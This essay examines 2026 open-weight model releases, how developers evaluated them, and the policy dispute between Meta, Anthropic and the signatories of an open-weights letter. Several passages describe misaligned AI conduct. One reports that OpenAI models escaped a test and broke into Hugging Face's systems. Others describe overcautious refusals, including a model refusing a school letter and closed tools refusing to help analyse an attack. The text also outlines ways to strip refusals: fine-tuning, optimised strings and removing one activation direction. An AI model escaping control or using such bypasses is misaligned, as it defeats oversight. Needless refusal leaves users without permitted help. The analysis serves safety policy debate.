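In August Meta changed direction. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported on 10 August that the company would concentrate on open-weight models and would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the model's newest version, in the following few weeks. Meta released the weights of a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, straight away. According to SiliconANGLE, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company's board would define criteria for judging the safety of its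 models.

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on 15 October, more than nine weeks later, under the name Muse Spark Open. It had launched two more models in the meantime.

| Date in 2026 | Model | How Meta released it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, with paid access for developers |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at first, with a promise to publish the weights |
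| August | Muse Glimmer | Open-weight, 30 billion parameters |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed, with no decision yet on the weights |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open-weight, 816 billion parameters, based on Muse Spark 1.2 |

(Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, so for practical purposes they are its weights.)

Meta identified one change between the August model and the October file, which was additional safety training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company added this training because open weights carry their own risks. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by a Meta team that works on this software for building AI models, adds that the training was meant to make the model harder to misuse when it runs without the filters and monitoring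 of Meta's services.

Meta also evaluated Muse Spark Open under its severe-risk policy, by then renamed the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It said that the model met the thresholds for release and that the results showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It put the detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report soon.

Meta did not explain in its release post why a few weeks became more than nine. It may have spent the time on safety work, or on the engineering that the post covers at greater length, such as making the model run well on several makers' chips. The post also leaves out whether the model would have met the thresholds without the extra training, and whether Meta tried to remove the refusals before deciding.

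Earlier in the year, Meta had found that Muse Spark 1.1 posed a high risk in chemistry and biology without its safeguards, and Meta couldn't rule out the same in cybersecurity. Muse Spark 1.2 came later and was probably at least as capable. Some of the safeguards that had made version 1.1 acceptable depended on Meta seeing how customers used the model.

There are several ways to square those findings with the October decision:

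- The extra training may have weakened the dangerous abilities themselves as well as strengthening the refusals.
- Meta may have changed its thresholds when it revised the policy.
- Other developers had published strong models since April, and Meta may have judged that Muse Spark Open added little to them.
- Meta may have treated the new refusals as a sufficient safeguard.

Meta's release post doesn't make clear which explanation is right. The first and third would be good reasons to release the model if the tests supported them. The fourth would be weak, because further training can remove refusals, as it did with gpt-oss. The PyTorch team announced on release day that its software already supported fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Muse Spark Open. Those tools are a large part of what makes open weights useful to honest developers, but they also make the safety training easier to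 undo.

The benchmarks give the third explanation some support. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) notes that three Chinese open-weight models beat Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, in Meta's own comparison. Kimi K3 led with 85, while Muse Spark Open scored 76.4. But Muse Spark Open came first on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can choose the tools a task requires from a set of 220 and use them in the right order. Neither benchmark tests for dangerous abilities. A good coding score is at most a rough indication of hacking skill, and it doesn't show what a model knows about pathogens.

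Muse Spark Open is also easier to run than its size suggests. Only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters are active at each step, and Meta ran it on two linked Apple desktop computers, whereas Kimi K3 needs data-centre chips. Someone who runs a model on desktops at home doesn't leave the customer record that renting data-centre machines creates with their owner. Test scores don't measure this sort of accessibility, which Thinking Machines said it had considered for Inkling.

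Meta released the model under a licence that forbids its use for military purposes or in critical infrastructure. Companies that sell the model as a hosted service need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. The licence gives Meta a legal claim against a business that ignores it, but it will not deter someone who already intends to commit a crime.

### An older model in the open, a newer one kept back

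Three days before publishing Muse Spark Open, Meta released a more capable model, Muse Wonder. The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026) reported that Muse Wonder would stay closed and that Meta would sell its best versions directly to businesses. In *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), Meta promised a full safety report later. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, said the company usually does not open its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

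Offering a model as a service before publishing its weights works something like a staged release. Meta offered Muse Spark 1.2 as a service for about two months before publishing the weights, and could have used that time to look for patterns of misuse. It does not mention doing so in its release post. The delay also makes commercial sense, since a company loses less by giving away an older model than its newest one. It is hard to tell from outside whether safety or commercial reasons decided the matter.

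The gap between the open model and the closed ones may also be narrower than the version numbers imply. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 2 September Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. Yet PyTorch describes Muse Spark Open as sharing the same base model as version 1.3. A base model is the product of the first and largest stage of training. Whatever makes version 1.3 better must therefore come mostly from later training, and a well-funded team could try to add something similar to the published weights. A reviewer who took the worst case seriously would want to test for that, and Meta was unusually well placed to do so because it already had the stronger version.

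### Kimi K3 and the eleven days

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day after Inkling came out, and published its weights on 27 July. The dates don't establish whether Moonshot used the eleven days in between to review the model. A developer might use such a gap to test for dangerous abilities or watch how people use the model, but it might equally use it to prepare the files, help hosting companies get ready, or earn some money while it is the only seller. The dates also don't show that Moonshot skipped testing, which it could have finished before the launch. To count the interval as a staged release, an outsider would need to know what the company was looking for and what it would have done if it had found it.

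Moonshot's Kimi K3 weights had been public for 80 days when Meta published Muse Spark Open. Anyone who assessed Meta's model by the marginal rule, which counts only the risk a model adds to what is already available, would have had to include Kimi K3 in the baseline. A published model enters the baseline even if nobody tested it well. If its developer missed a dangerous ability, the next developer may find the same ability in its own model and correctly conclude that its model adds little risk.

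### RAND's survey of 37 model families

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated open-weight models released from the start of 2025 through April 2026, which gives a more systematic picture of usual practice than a few well-known releases can. The American research institution RAND published their paper, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, on 4 May. They argue that developers still rely on evaluation practices designed mostly for closed models, which miss risks specific to open weights, and they propose alternatives that they call proportional evaluation.

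Of the 37 model families counted, one fulfilled all four approaches labeled PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none. Since "most" means at least 19, no more than 17 fulfilled some but not all of the four.

Counting by family describes developers' habits better than the public's exposure, because a family that millions of people use counts the same as one that hardly anyone downloads. The survey covers how developers tested their models, and a poorly tested model may still be harmless. Even so, the result suggests that the gpt-oss review was unusual for its time. Özcan and colleagues had complained that DeepSeek and Alibaba presented nothing comparable, but the survey suggests that those two companies were closer to the norm than OpenAI was.

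The survey period includes gpt-oss but ends before the other releases in this section. Inkling, Kimi K3, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open all came out between July and October 2026, and the survey also predates Kimi K3.1 Pro. The first Muse Spark came out in April, but the survey excludes it because it was a closed model. Practice may have improved since the survey period, but the survey can't show whether it did. Thinking Machines, at least, brought in four outside testers and tested its models with their refusals removed.

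## The case for open release as a check on concentrated power

Supporters of open release can accept that most developers test too little and still think withholding weights is the bigger risk. They argue that an AI model that can break into computers is most dangerous when only one company or government has it. The fullest version of this argument is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Mark Zuckerberg published on 10 August 2026, the day the company promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

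### Zuckerberg's balance of power

The essay is about superintelligence, meaning AI whose abilities exceed those of humans. Many researchers hope to make such a system safe by giving it good values. Zuckerberg thinks this can't work for a single system, however long they spend on it, because people's values conflict and the system would have to favour some people's values over others'. "There is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence," he writes. He mentions a leading model that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Plenty of parents would disagree, and if that were the only model, they would have no alternative.

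Zuckerberg would rely on rivalry to check power, as democracies do. They divide power among people and institutions that have reasons to stop one another from abusing it, rather than waiting for a ruler whose values suit everybody. He wants as many people and businesses as possible to have AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their owners, and wants each agent to pursue its owner's goals. He would also like several leading laboratories to build models with different values.

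On this reasoning, the worst thing a laboratory can do is train a very powerful model and keep it for itself, even if it sincerely does so for safety, because no other system could check that model. Zuckerberg accepts that releasing capable models carries risks, but he considers the risk of one laboratory holding an unchecked model greater.

A company can keep a model's weights closed and still let other people use the model by selling access to it. Much of Zuckerberg's own plan is a service of this kind, with free and paid agents for billions of people. So his argument supports wide access more directly than it supports published weights. It justifies publishing the weights only with the further claim that a company running everyone's agents would have too much power over the people who use them.

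Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that opposes Meta's business model, makes that claim about Meta. Its senior policy counsel, Matt Lane, agrees with Zuckerberg that people need AI systems they can examine and control. But Lane would consider the cause lost if everyone who used AI ran a Meta model, even a fully open one. He suspects Meta of copying Google's strategy with Android, which was to win the market with free software and then add parts that Google controls.

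The balance also depends on whether people can control their agents at all. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, doubts that Meta or anyone else could control something far more capable than humans. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that Aguirre pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. Zuckerberg's essay argues that people won't adopt agents they distrust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising them, developers must have solved the control problem. That seems too quick, because wide use would show that people trust their agents with everyday tasks, and an agent could handle those well for years without anyone learning what it does when the stakes are high.

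Zuckerberg himself raises the harder problem that an AI system able to improve itself might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same amount of electricity, and could then overtake everyone else combined. He suggests that several laboratories might reach this point at about the same time, and he wants companies committed to individual users to own enough computing power to keep up. Published weights might help a rival catch up, but the rival would still need the computing power.

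### The lawyer and the hacker

In one of Zuckerberg's thought experiments, only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, which gives that person an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, the advantage would disappear, and Zuckerberg expects verdicts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better representation than the other.

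The second half of the story works because a court has a judge, who can decide on the merits if the lawyers are equally good. But both sides also need to get the same amount of work out of their lawyers, and having the same model doesn't guarantee that. A landlord's agent might use a week of computing time on a dispute while the tenant's agent uses a minute. Zuckerberg relies on this kind of difference later in the essay, when he reassures readers that the police and the military will get more intelligence than criminals from the same models because they will have more computing power. A rich litigant would have the same advantage over a poor one.

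The other thought experiment replaces the lawyer with a superintelligence for cybersecurity. If only one person had it, that person could break into almost any system. Zuckerberg thinks systems would become more secure than they are now if everyone had it, because the superintelligence would help strengthen and update them all.

Cybersecurity has no judge to decide between the two sides, and equally skilled attackers and defenders don't simply cancel each other out. Wide access makes systems safer only if defenders find the flaws and install the fixes before attackers exploit them, on nearly every system that matters. Zuckerberg is confident that this will happen once superintelligence can make most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, he wants a hurried effort to strengthen critical systems, which suggests that he doesn't expect wide access to be enough by itself at first.

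### The open letter of 24 July

On 24 July, seventeen days before the essay, Microsoft and 24 other companies and groups made a more practical case to the American government in "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, and the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Almost 200 Silicon Valley companies, most of them small, had already asked the administration not to cut off their access, according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*.

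The signatories begin their argument with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose successors wrote the software that now supports most of the internet. They expect open weights to do something similar for AI, and they make four main claims.

- **Competition.** A start-up or university can build on a published model without training its own or paying top prices for every task. Developers then have to compete, and so do the companies that sell chips, computing time and applications.
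- **Control.** A customer that runs its own copy keeps its data and can adapt the model, and it doesn't get locked into one supplier.
- **Defence.** Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect attacks and rehearse their responses.
- **Transparency.** Outsiders can examine a published model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

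Supporters soon had an example for the claim about defence. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* recounts that closed AI tools refused to help analyse the attack, so Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. Because the attacking models came from a closed laboratory, the incident also supports the letter's claim that closed models aren't safe just because they are closed.

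The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights, but they ask for rigorous evaluation and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" instead of a ban. That standard is reasonable for most products, but when a harm is demonstrated after weights are published, it is too late for the developer to withdraw them. The letter doesn't specify whether evaluation should come before release, so a signatory could support either the Thinking Machines review of Inkling or no review before release.

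The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the leading sellers of closed models, were not among them. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), datelined the same Friday, reported 32 signatories, which now included OpenAI. Google signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The count had reached 235 by 2 August, according to software developer Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and Microsoft put it above 270 a day later.

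Anthropic still had not signed the letter. On 27 July Dario Amodei wrote in a post published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He agreed with the letter that these models widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses, but disagreed with it about defence.

### A supplier that can't take the model back

Many supporters outside the largest AI companies value open weights mainly because they reduce dependence on a supplier. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing security concerns, effectively forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market temporarily. A business that had built its product on Fable 5 had to switch to another model or wait, whereas nobody could have turned off a model it was running from downloaded weights on its own machines. The British government later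 began to assess how losing access to American models would affect the country's economy and security, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

Supporters and critics of open release both argue from the fact that nobody can recall published weights. Criminals can keep using a dangerous model, but a hospital can also keep using a helpful one after its supplier goes bankrupt or its government falls out with the United States. A reliable way to recall weights would reduce the danger, but it would also take away much of that independence.

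The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), by Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection, an AI company that signed the letter, adds an argument about resilience. When everyone relies on the same product, one fault can spread everywhere, as in 2024, when a failure at the security company CrowdStrike caused computer outages worldwide. An economy that runs on three companies' models is vulnerable to the same kind of failure. Publishing weights helps only if people use a variety of models, since a flaw in one very popular open model would spread just as widely.

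Some organisations also can't send some of their work to another company's servers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for analysing sensitive data, for regulated work and for authorised security testing.

Researchers also want the weights so that they can study models independently. Kostanyan complains that closed laboratories design and grade their own safety tests, while most independent researchers can't inspect the weights or repeat the evaluations. A laboratory that invites outsiders in can still set the terms, as OpenAI did with METR. But anyone who has downloaded gpt-oss can study its internal workings and publish what they find without asking OpenAI. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that does such research, signed the letter.

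A developer could meet part of this need by giving the weights only to selected researchers under contract. For a dangerous model, that would be much safer than open release. But the developer would choose its own examiners, and it may not choose researchers who expect to find something embarrassing.

### When the review itself is the danger

If a capability is dangerous because only one party has it, a long review prolongs the danger, since the developer has the model during the review and the public doesn't. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because its hacking ability might have reached the company's "critical" level, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. By Zuckerberg's reasoning, that caution left one company with an ability that others lacked. But OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security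 rules, and a developer gains less from a delay when it restricts its own use of the model.

Delay may also help foreign competitors. In the essay Meta published, Zuckerberg argues that companies copy one another's advances within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable. A policy that slowed American releases by one month, he argues, could let foreign models get ahead. He allows that if American laboratories had a longer lead, taking more time over new risks might be safer. He therefore objects mainly to a fixed timetable for every model.

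David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, goes further and calls a regulator a "DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. He argues that models would have to wait for testing and approval, while China would not accept the same constraints. Kahn replies that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The restaurants show that competition can survive regulation, but competitors are less likely to overtake a restaurant during a month's delay than to overtake an AI model. China's labelling rules are also weak evidence that it would hold back a strong model for safety testing.

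Sacks's other objection is that advanced AI is "too powerful to centralize". Anyone who can block a release has some power over who gets to use AI. A government agency could favour companies it likes, or keep the strongest models for its own use. Large companies might also shape the rules so that smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Economists call this regulatory capture, and Sacks accuses Anthropic of attempting it. Amodei answers that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt smaller companies or apply only to the most capable models.

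Such exemptions answer the objection about cost, at least for start-ups that stay behind the leading developers, but they don't stop an official from misusing the power to block a release. The American government showed that it was willing to use such power in June, when Anthropic's models were withdrawn before the government had finished setting up a process for reviewing models. Refusing to create a formal review would not remove that power, and a review with published criteria might make it harder to abuse.

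### What the signatories stand to gain

Many of the letter's signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells more chips when thousands of organisations run their own models. Replit builds software tools on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini that it would welcome lower prices. Palantir is working with Nvidia on custom open-weight models for American government agencies, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. OpenAI mostly sells closed models, but Forlini thinks it may worry about a government that decides which models companies can offer.

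Meta has interests beyond the letter. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, notes that Zuckerberg's essay also calls for faster construction of data centres and legal protection for distillation, both of which would help Meta. The company's commitment to openness has also varied. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, according to Fortune (2025). By July 2025 he was promising to be "careful about what we choose to open source", VentureBeat reported. Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed at launch in April 2026, although his 2024 argument for openness applied equally to it.

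These interests help explain why people make the argument, but whether it is right depends on its premises. If Nvidia's profits were enough to refute the letter, Anthropic's income from closed models would also refute Amodei's reply, and readers would have to ignore nearly everyone who knows the industry. Interests matter most when readers have to take a claim on trust, such as Meta's statement that Muse Spark Open met its safety thresholds. They matter less for the claim that published models bring prices down, which outsiders can check.

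Some organizations without the same interest also agree. Fight for the Future has no models or chips to sell and dislikes Meta, yet it reaches much the same view of open AI. Google signed the letter although it sells mostly closed models, and so did Amazon, which is Anthropic's largest investor according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). These signatures add some support, though perhaps not much, since signing a letter takes little effort and Amazon also sells computing time.

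### Equal tools, unequal results

The case for open release is weakest where it assumes that equal access to a model leads to equal results. An attacker needs to find only one way into a system, while its owner has to close all of them, so the owner can have a much harder task even when both use the same model.

In an invented example, an attacker and a system's owner use the same model to search the system, which has 20 flaws. Each has a 90% chance of finding any particular flaw. The owner repairs the flaws it finds, so the attacker gets in by finding at least one that the owner missed. For a single flaw, the chance that the attacker finds it and the owner misses it is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. Over 20 flaws, the attacker's chance of getting in is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%.

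| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Repairs the owner installs | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | All | 85% |
| 99% | All | 18% |
| 99% | 9 in 10 | 90% |

The second row supports Zuckerberg, because giving everyone a better model makes the system much safer even though the attacker has it too. In the third row, the owner fails to install one repair in ten, and the whole gain disappears. The calculation treats the two searches as independent, which is probably too pessimistic, because two copies of the same model would tend to find the same flaws. But a better model doesn't by itself make a hospital install its updates. The calculation shows only that equal access doesn't settle the question, which depends on evidence of how real attackers and defenders have fared.

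In his post for Anthropic, Amodei gives the example of biology, where he fears the imbalance could be much larger. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defenders would need years to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, even if all went well. Giving them the same model would speed up some of that work, but it would speed up manufacturing and clinical trials less. Amodei doesn't claim to know that biology will turn out this way, and he wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions.

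Zuckerberg partly anticipates the problem when he writes that society must make sure its defenders always have more power and resources than attackers. Publishing weights can't meet that condition, since attackers and defenders download the same file. Defenders need another advantage, such as more computing power, earlier access or stronger models that remain closed. Each of these returns some power to governments and large companies, so the balance Zuckerberg wants requires some of the concentration he warns against.

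He is less sure about biological weapons. He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem, and he would rather control physical materials than knowledge. If harmful examples appeared, he would change strategy. That is a sensible way to handle harms that start small, but Platformer objects that he never explains how to handle a harm that nobody can correct afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic.

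## The case for testing first and opening in stages

Like Zuckerberg, most people who want tests before release want AI to be widely available, but they disagree with him about when to look for danger. On biological weapons, he would change strategy if harmful examples appeared, whereas they would test first and then publish whatever the evidence justifies.

Some proponents want a law requiring developers to test their most capable models. Others ask developers to widen access step by step and to stop if they find something alarming. Dario Amodei, whose company sells closed models, is a prominent advocate of mandatory testing. Thinking Machines, which publishes weights, has described how gradual access might work.

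### Amodei's statement of 27 July

Anthropic published Amodei's reply to the open letter three days after the letter appeared. The reply begins with a ban that American officials were considering on businesses' use of Chinese open-weight models. Amodei denied that Anthropic wanted such a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good.

He has two fears about AI, and he thinks a ban would help with neither. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or for repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the government's models are open, since the worst one might be trained in secret and given only to an army. His secondary fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning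 that they act against their developers' intentions. Open-weight models may well increase these risks, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But the attackers are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses, so a ban on those businesses would not stop them.

Amodei proposes three other measures: keeping powerful chips out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment. He welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models entirely, such as those from start-ups and universities. The tests would establish whether open-weight models add risk.

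Even if open and closed models faced the same tests, the results would often differ. Meta judged the first Muse Spark acceptable as a service partly because it could monitor how people used the model. A tester assessing the same model for open release could not have counted that monitoring, so the model could pass as a service but fail as an open release. Supporters of open release might call that an indirect ban, at least for the strongest models. Amodei could answer, correctly, that the risks differ. But the effect of his policy would then depend heavily on how much risk is acceptable under the tests, and he doesn't specify a level.

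Amodei also rejects two claims he attributes to the letter: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In the letter on Microsoft's site, the signatories wrote more cautiously that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Neither statement implies that defenders gain more. The two sides are closer on the facts than Amodei's reply suggests, and they disagree mainly about what to do while the facts are uncertain. The signatories want governments to avoid "premature restrictions". Amodei, who fears that a defence against an engineered virus would take years, wants the tests done before anyone can download the model.

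Amodei concedes that the tests would have to be global to be effective, with even the Chinese Communist Party taking part. A government can stop a company from selling an untested service within its borders, but it can't easily keep out a file published abroad. Moonshot released Kimi K3 from Beijing, so an American law alone would probably not have kept it off the internet. Amodei thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China, too, has an interest in preventing biological attacks. By November the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei (2026) welcomed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Countries can agree to report incidents much more easily than they can agree to hold back a model that fails a test.

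Without such an agreement, the policy would have to rely partly on chip controls, which Amodei argues would hamper the training of models beyond the reach of American law. American developers would then face tests, while Chinese developers would face a shortage of chips. This difference follows from his fears, but it makes his policy as a whole less even-handed than its testing rule.

### Which models the tests would cover

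In June, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) described a system of compulsory tests. The rules would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The developer would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would publish a summary of the results and regularly bring in at least one independent evaluator, who would see its most capable models and its latest risk report, unredacted. Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make such tests mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

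The financial thresholds exempt small companies, but they work poorly for open-weight models, because a developer that gives its models away may earn little from them. A hypothetical developer might train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, earn $200 million a year from AI and spend $600 million a year on research. It would exceed the computing threshold but neither of the financial ones, so it could publish the weights without a compulsory test, however dangerous the model was.

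Amodei's July statement would cover that model, since it applies to anything "sufficiently capable". Anthropic's framework also allows for a later threshold based on ability, in case dangerous models become cheaper to train. That would close the gap, but someone would have to measure a model's abilities before knowing whether the law required testing. A short screening test for all large models might be enough, if small developers could afford to run it.

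Anthropic has since turned the framework into a draft federal bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company promised to revise the draft after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Testing remained among the five principles for legislation that Amodei proposed on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his proposals included government power to block unsafe models.

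### Who gains from compulsory tests

Anthropic has a great deal to lose from free models that are nearly as good as its own. By August 2026 its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures that Kahn cites. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI's risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. He questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

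Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, who accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, said the company was using safety concerns to defend its business model. Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* reports a related charge that Anthropic was lobbying to hamstring its Chinese competitors. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

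In a post on X in August, Amodei argued that Anthropic's proposals would help its challengers. The company had urged the government to test the most advanced models more rigorously than the rest, which would slow the leaders and let others catch up. He also disputed that regulation always concentrates power. He wrote that courts protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does, even if they can seem stuffy and elitist. Fair procedures can similarly limit what powerful companies do.

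Amodei's opposition to a ban is good evidence against the broadest version of the charge, because a ban on Chinese models would have protected Anthropic without requiring tests of its own models. It doesn't rule out a narrower one. His proposals exempt small developers, who are little threat to Anthropic, and would apply the strictest tests to the open-weight developers whose models come closest to Claude. Anthropic would face those tests too, but it could count monitoring and account bans among its safeguards. Anthropic would also be giving more power to a government that had already used its powers against the company. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that the Trump administration restricted two of Anthropic's models in June and that Anthropic publicly disagreed with the decision.

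People with no model to sell have also called for mandatory tests. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, did so the week before Amodei's statement, as Shepard and Eastland note.

### How staged release changed its meaning

A developer can also widen access gradually without a law requiring it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it feared people would misuse, and called the approach "staged release". It had trained four sizes of the model and published them over nine months, smallest first.

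OpenAI released the 124-million-parameter version in February. In May it released the 355-million-parameter version, along with text samples from all four sizes, so that others could study the models' biases and train people and software to recognise machine-written text. It published the 774-million-parameter version in August, with a report on the release, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter version in November.

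Each of these releases was permanent, so OpenAI controlled only the sizes it hadn't yet published. It could learn from how people used the smaller versions, but a small model is a poor guide to abilities that appear only in a larger one. This would be a serious weakness if a developer used the same method for a model that might help with weapons.

Developers later began to sell access to models that they ran on their own machines, and "staged release" came to mean gradually letting more people use the same model. The term no longer has a precise definition. A developer might start with a few trusted customers, or launch the model without letting anyone fine-tune it. People can then try the actual model whose weights may be published, while the developer can still withdraw it. But the developer can stop expanding access at any point and still say that it released the model in stages, whereas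 with GPT-2 everyone knew that there were four sizes and could see which were missing.

### The stages that Thinking Machines proposes

Murati, who runs Thinking Machines, was at OpenAI when it withheld the full GPT-2. In the post explaining the Inkling release, Thinking Machines asks both whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. A model that is too risky to publish today might be safe enough next year if companies have repaired their software or researchers have built better defences by then, because an attacker could do less with the same weights.

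The company's rule is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. The rule doesn't set a fixed order or guarantee that every model will reach the final stage.

| Stage | What people can learn | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders use the model as a service | Which weaknesses it can find, and how to fix them | Who gets in, the filters and the monitoring; it can cut off access |
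| Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the developer's machines | Whether further training makes it better at detecting or blocking attacks | The weights, the monitoring and access |
| Vetted researchers study its internal workings | How its safeguards fail, and the most it could do after alteration | The choice of researchers and the terms |
| The public uses a monitored service | How people try to misuse it | The filters, accounts and access |
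| Anyone downloads the weights | Whatever outsiders find and choose to share | Almost nothing beyond the licence terms |

**Early access for defenders.** Thinking Machines cites the example of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for a closed model called Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic said the model was too dangerous to release publicly, and gave it to a small group of trusted organisations so they could prepare their defences. Security researchers do something similar when they report a flaw privately to the software's maker, so that the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it.

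The benefit of such a head start depends on how quickly people install the repairs. Suppose a million computers have a flaw and defenders get a model three months before its weights become public. If owners repair half of the remaining computers each month, 125,000 will still be vulnerable on release day, compared with 729,000 if they repair a tenth each month. Anthropic could extend the head start because its model was closed. A developer that publishes weights has to decide when enough repairs are in place, and then can't reverse the decision. Thinking Machines adds that the stages have to move quickly because AI is advancing so fast that what defenders learn may soon be out of date.

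Hosted fine-tuning services, such as Thinking Machines' Tinker, let customers train a model on their own data without receiving the weights. The provider can watch what customers do and stop them. Thinking Machines accepts that this allows more serious misuse than ordinary access does, but less serious misuse than publishing the weights would. It gives two examples of fine-tuning for defence. The winners of a cybersecurity contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, trained a model to find and fix software flaws, and OpenAI turned gpt-oss into models that check content against a written safety policy. OpenAI already had the gpt-oss weights, so its example shows that fine-tuning is useful for defence but not that outsiders could do the same work through a hosted service.

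Thinking Machines believes hosted fine-tuning captures most of the benefits of openness. That may be true for a start-up that wants a model suited to its product, but it isn't true for a law firm that can't send its clients' papers to another company, or for a business that wants a model no supplier can switch off. Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in this stage, since Tinker is its product. It has, however, offered grants of up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models, according to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants*.

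Outside researchers who can examine a model's internal workings find problems they couldn't find by talking to it. By studying open weights, researchers learned that carefully optimised strings of text can get past refusals, that removing a single direction in the model's internal activity can switch refusals off, and that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Thinking Machines compares this work to crash-testing cars.

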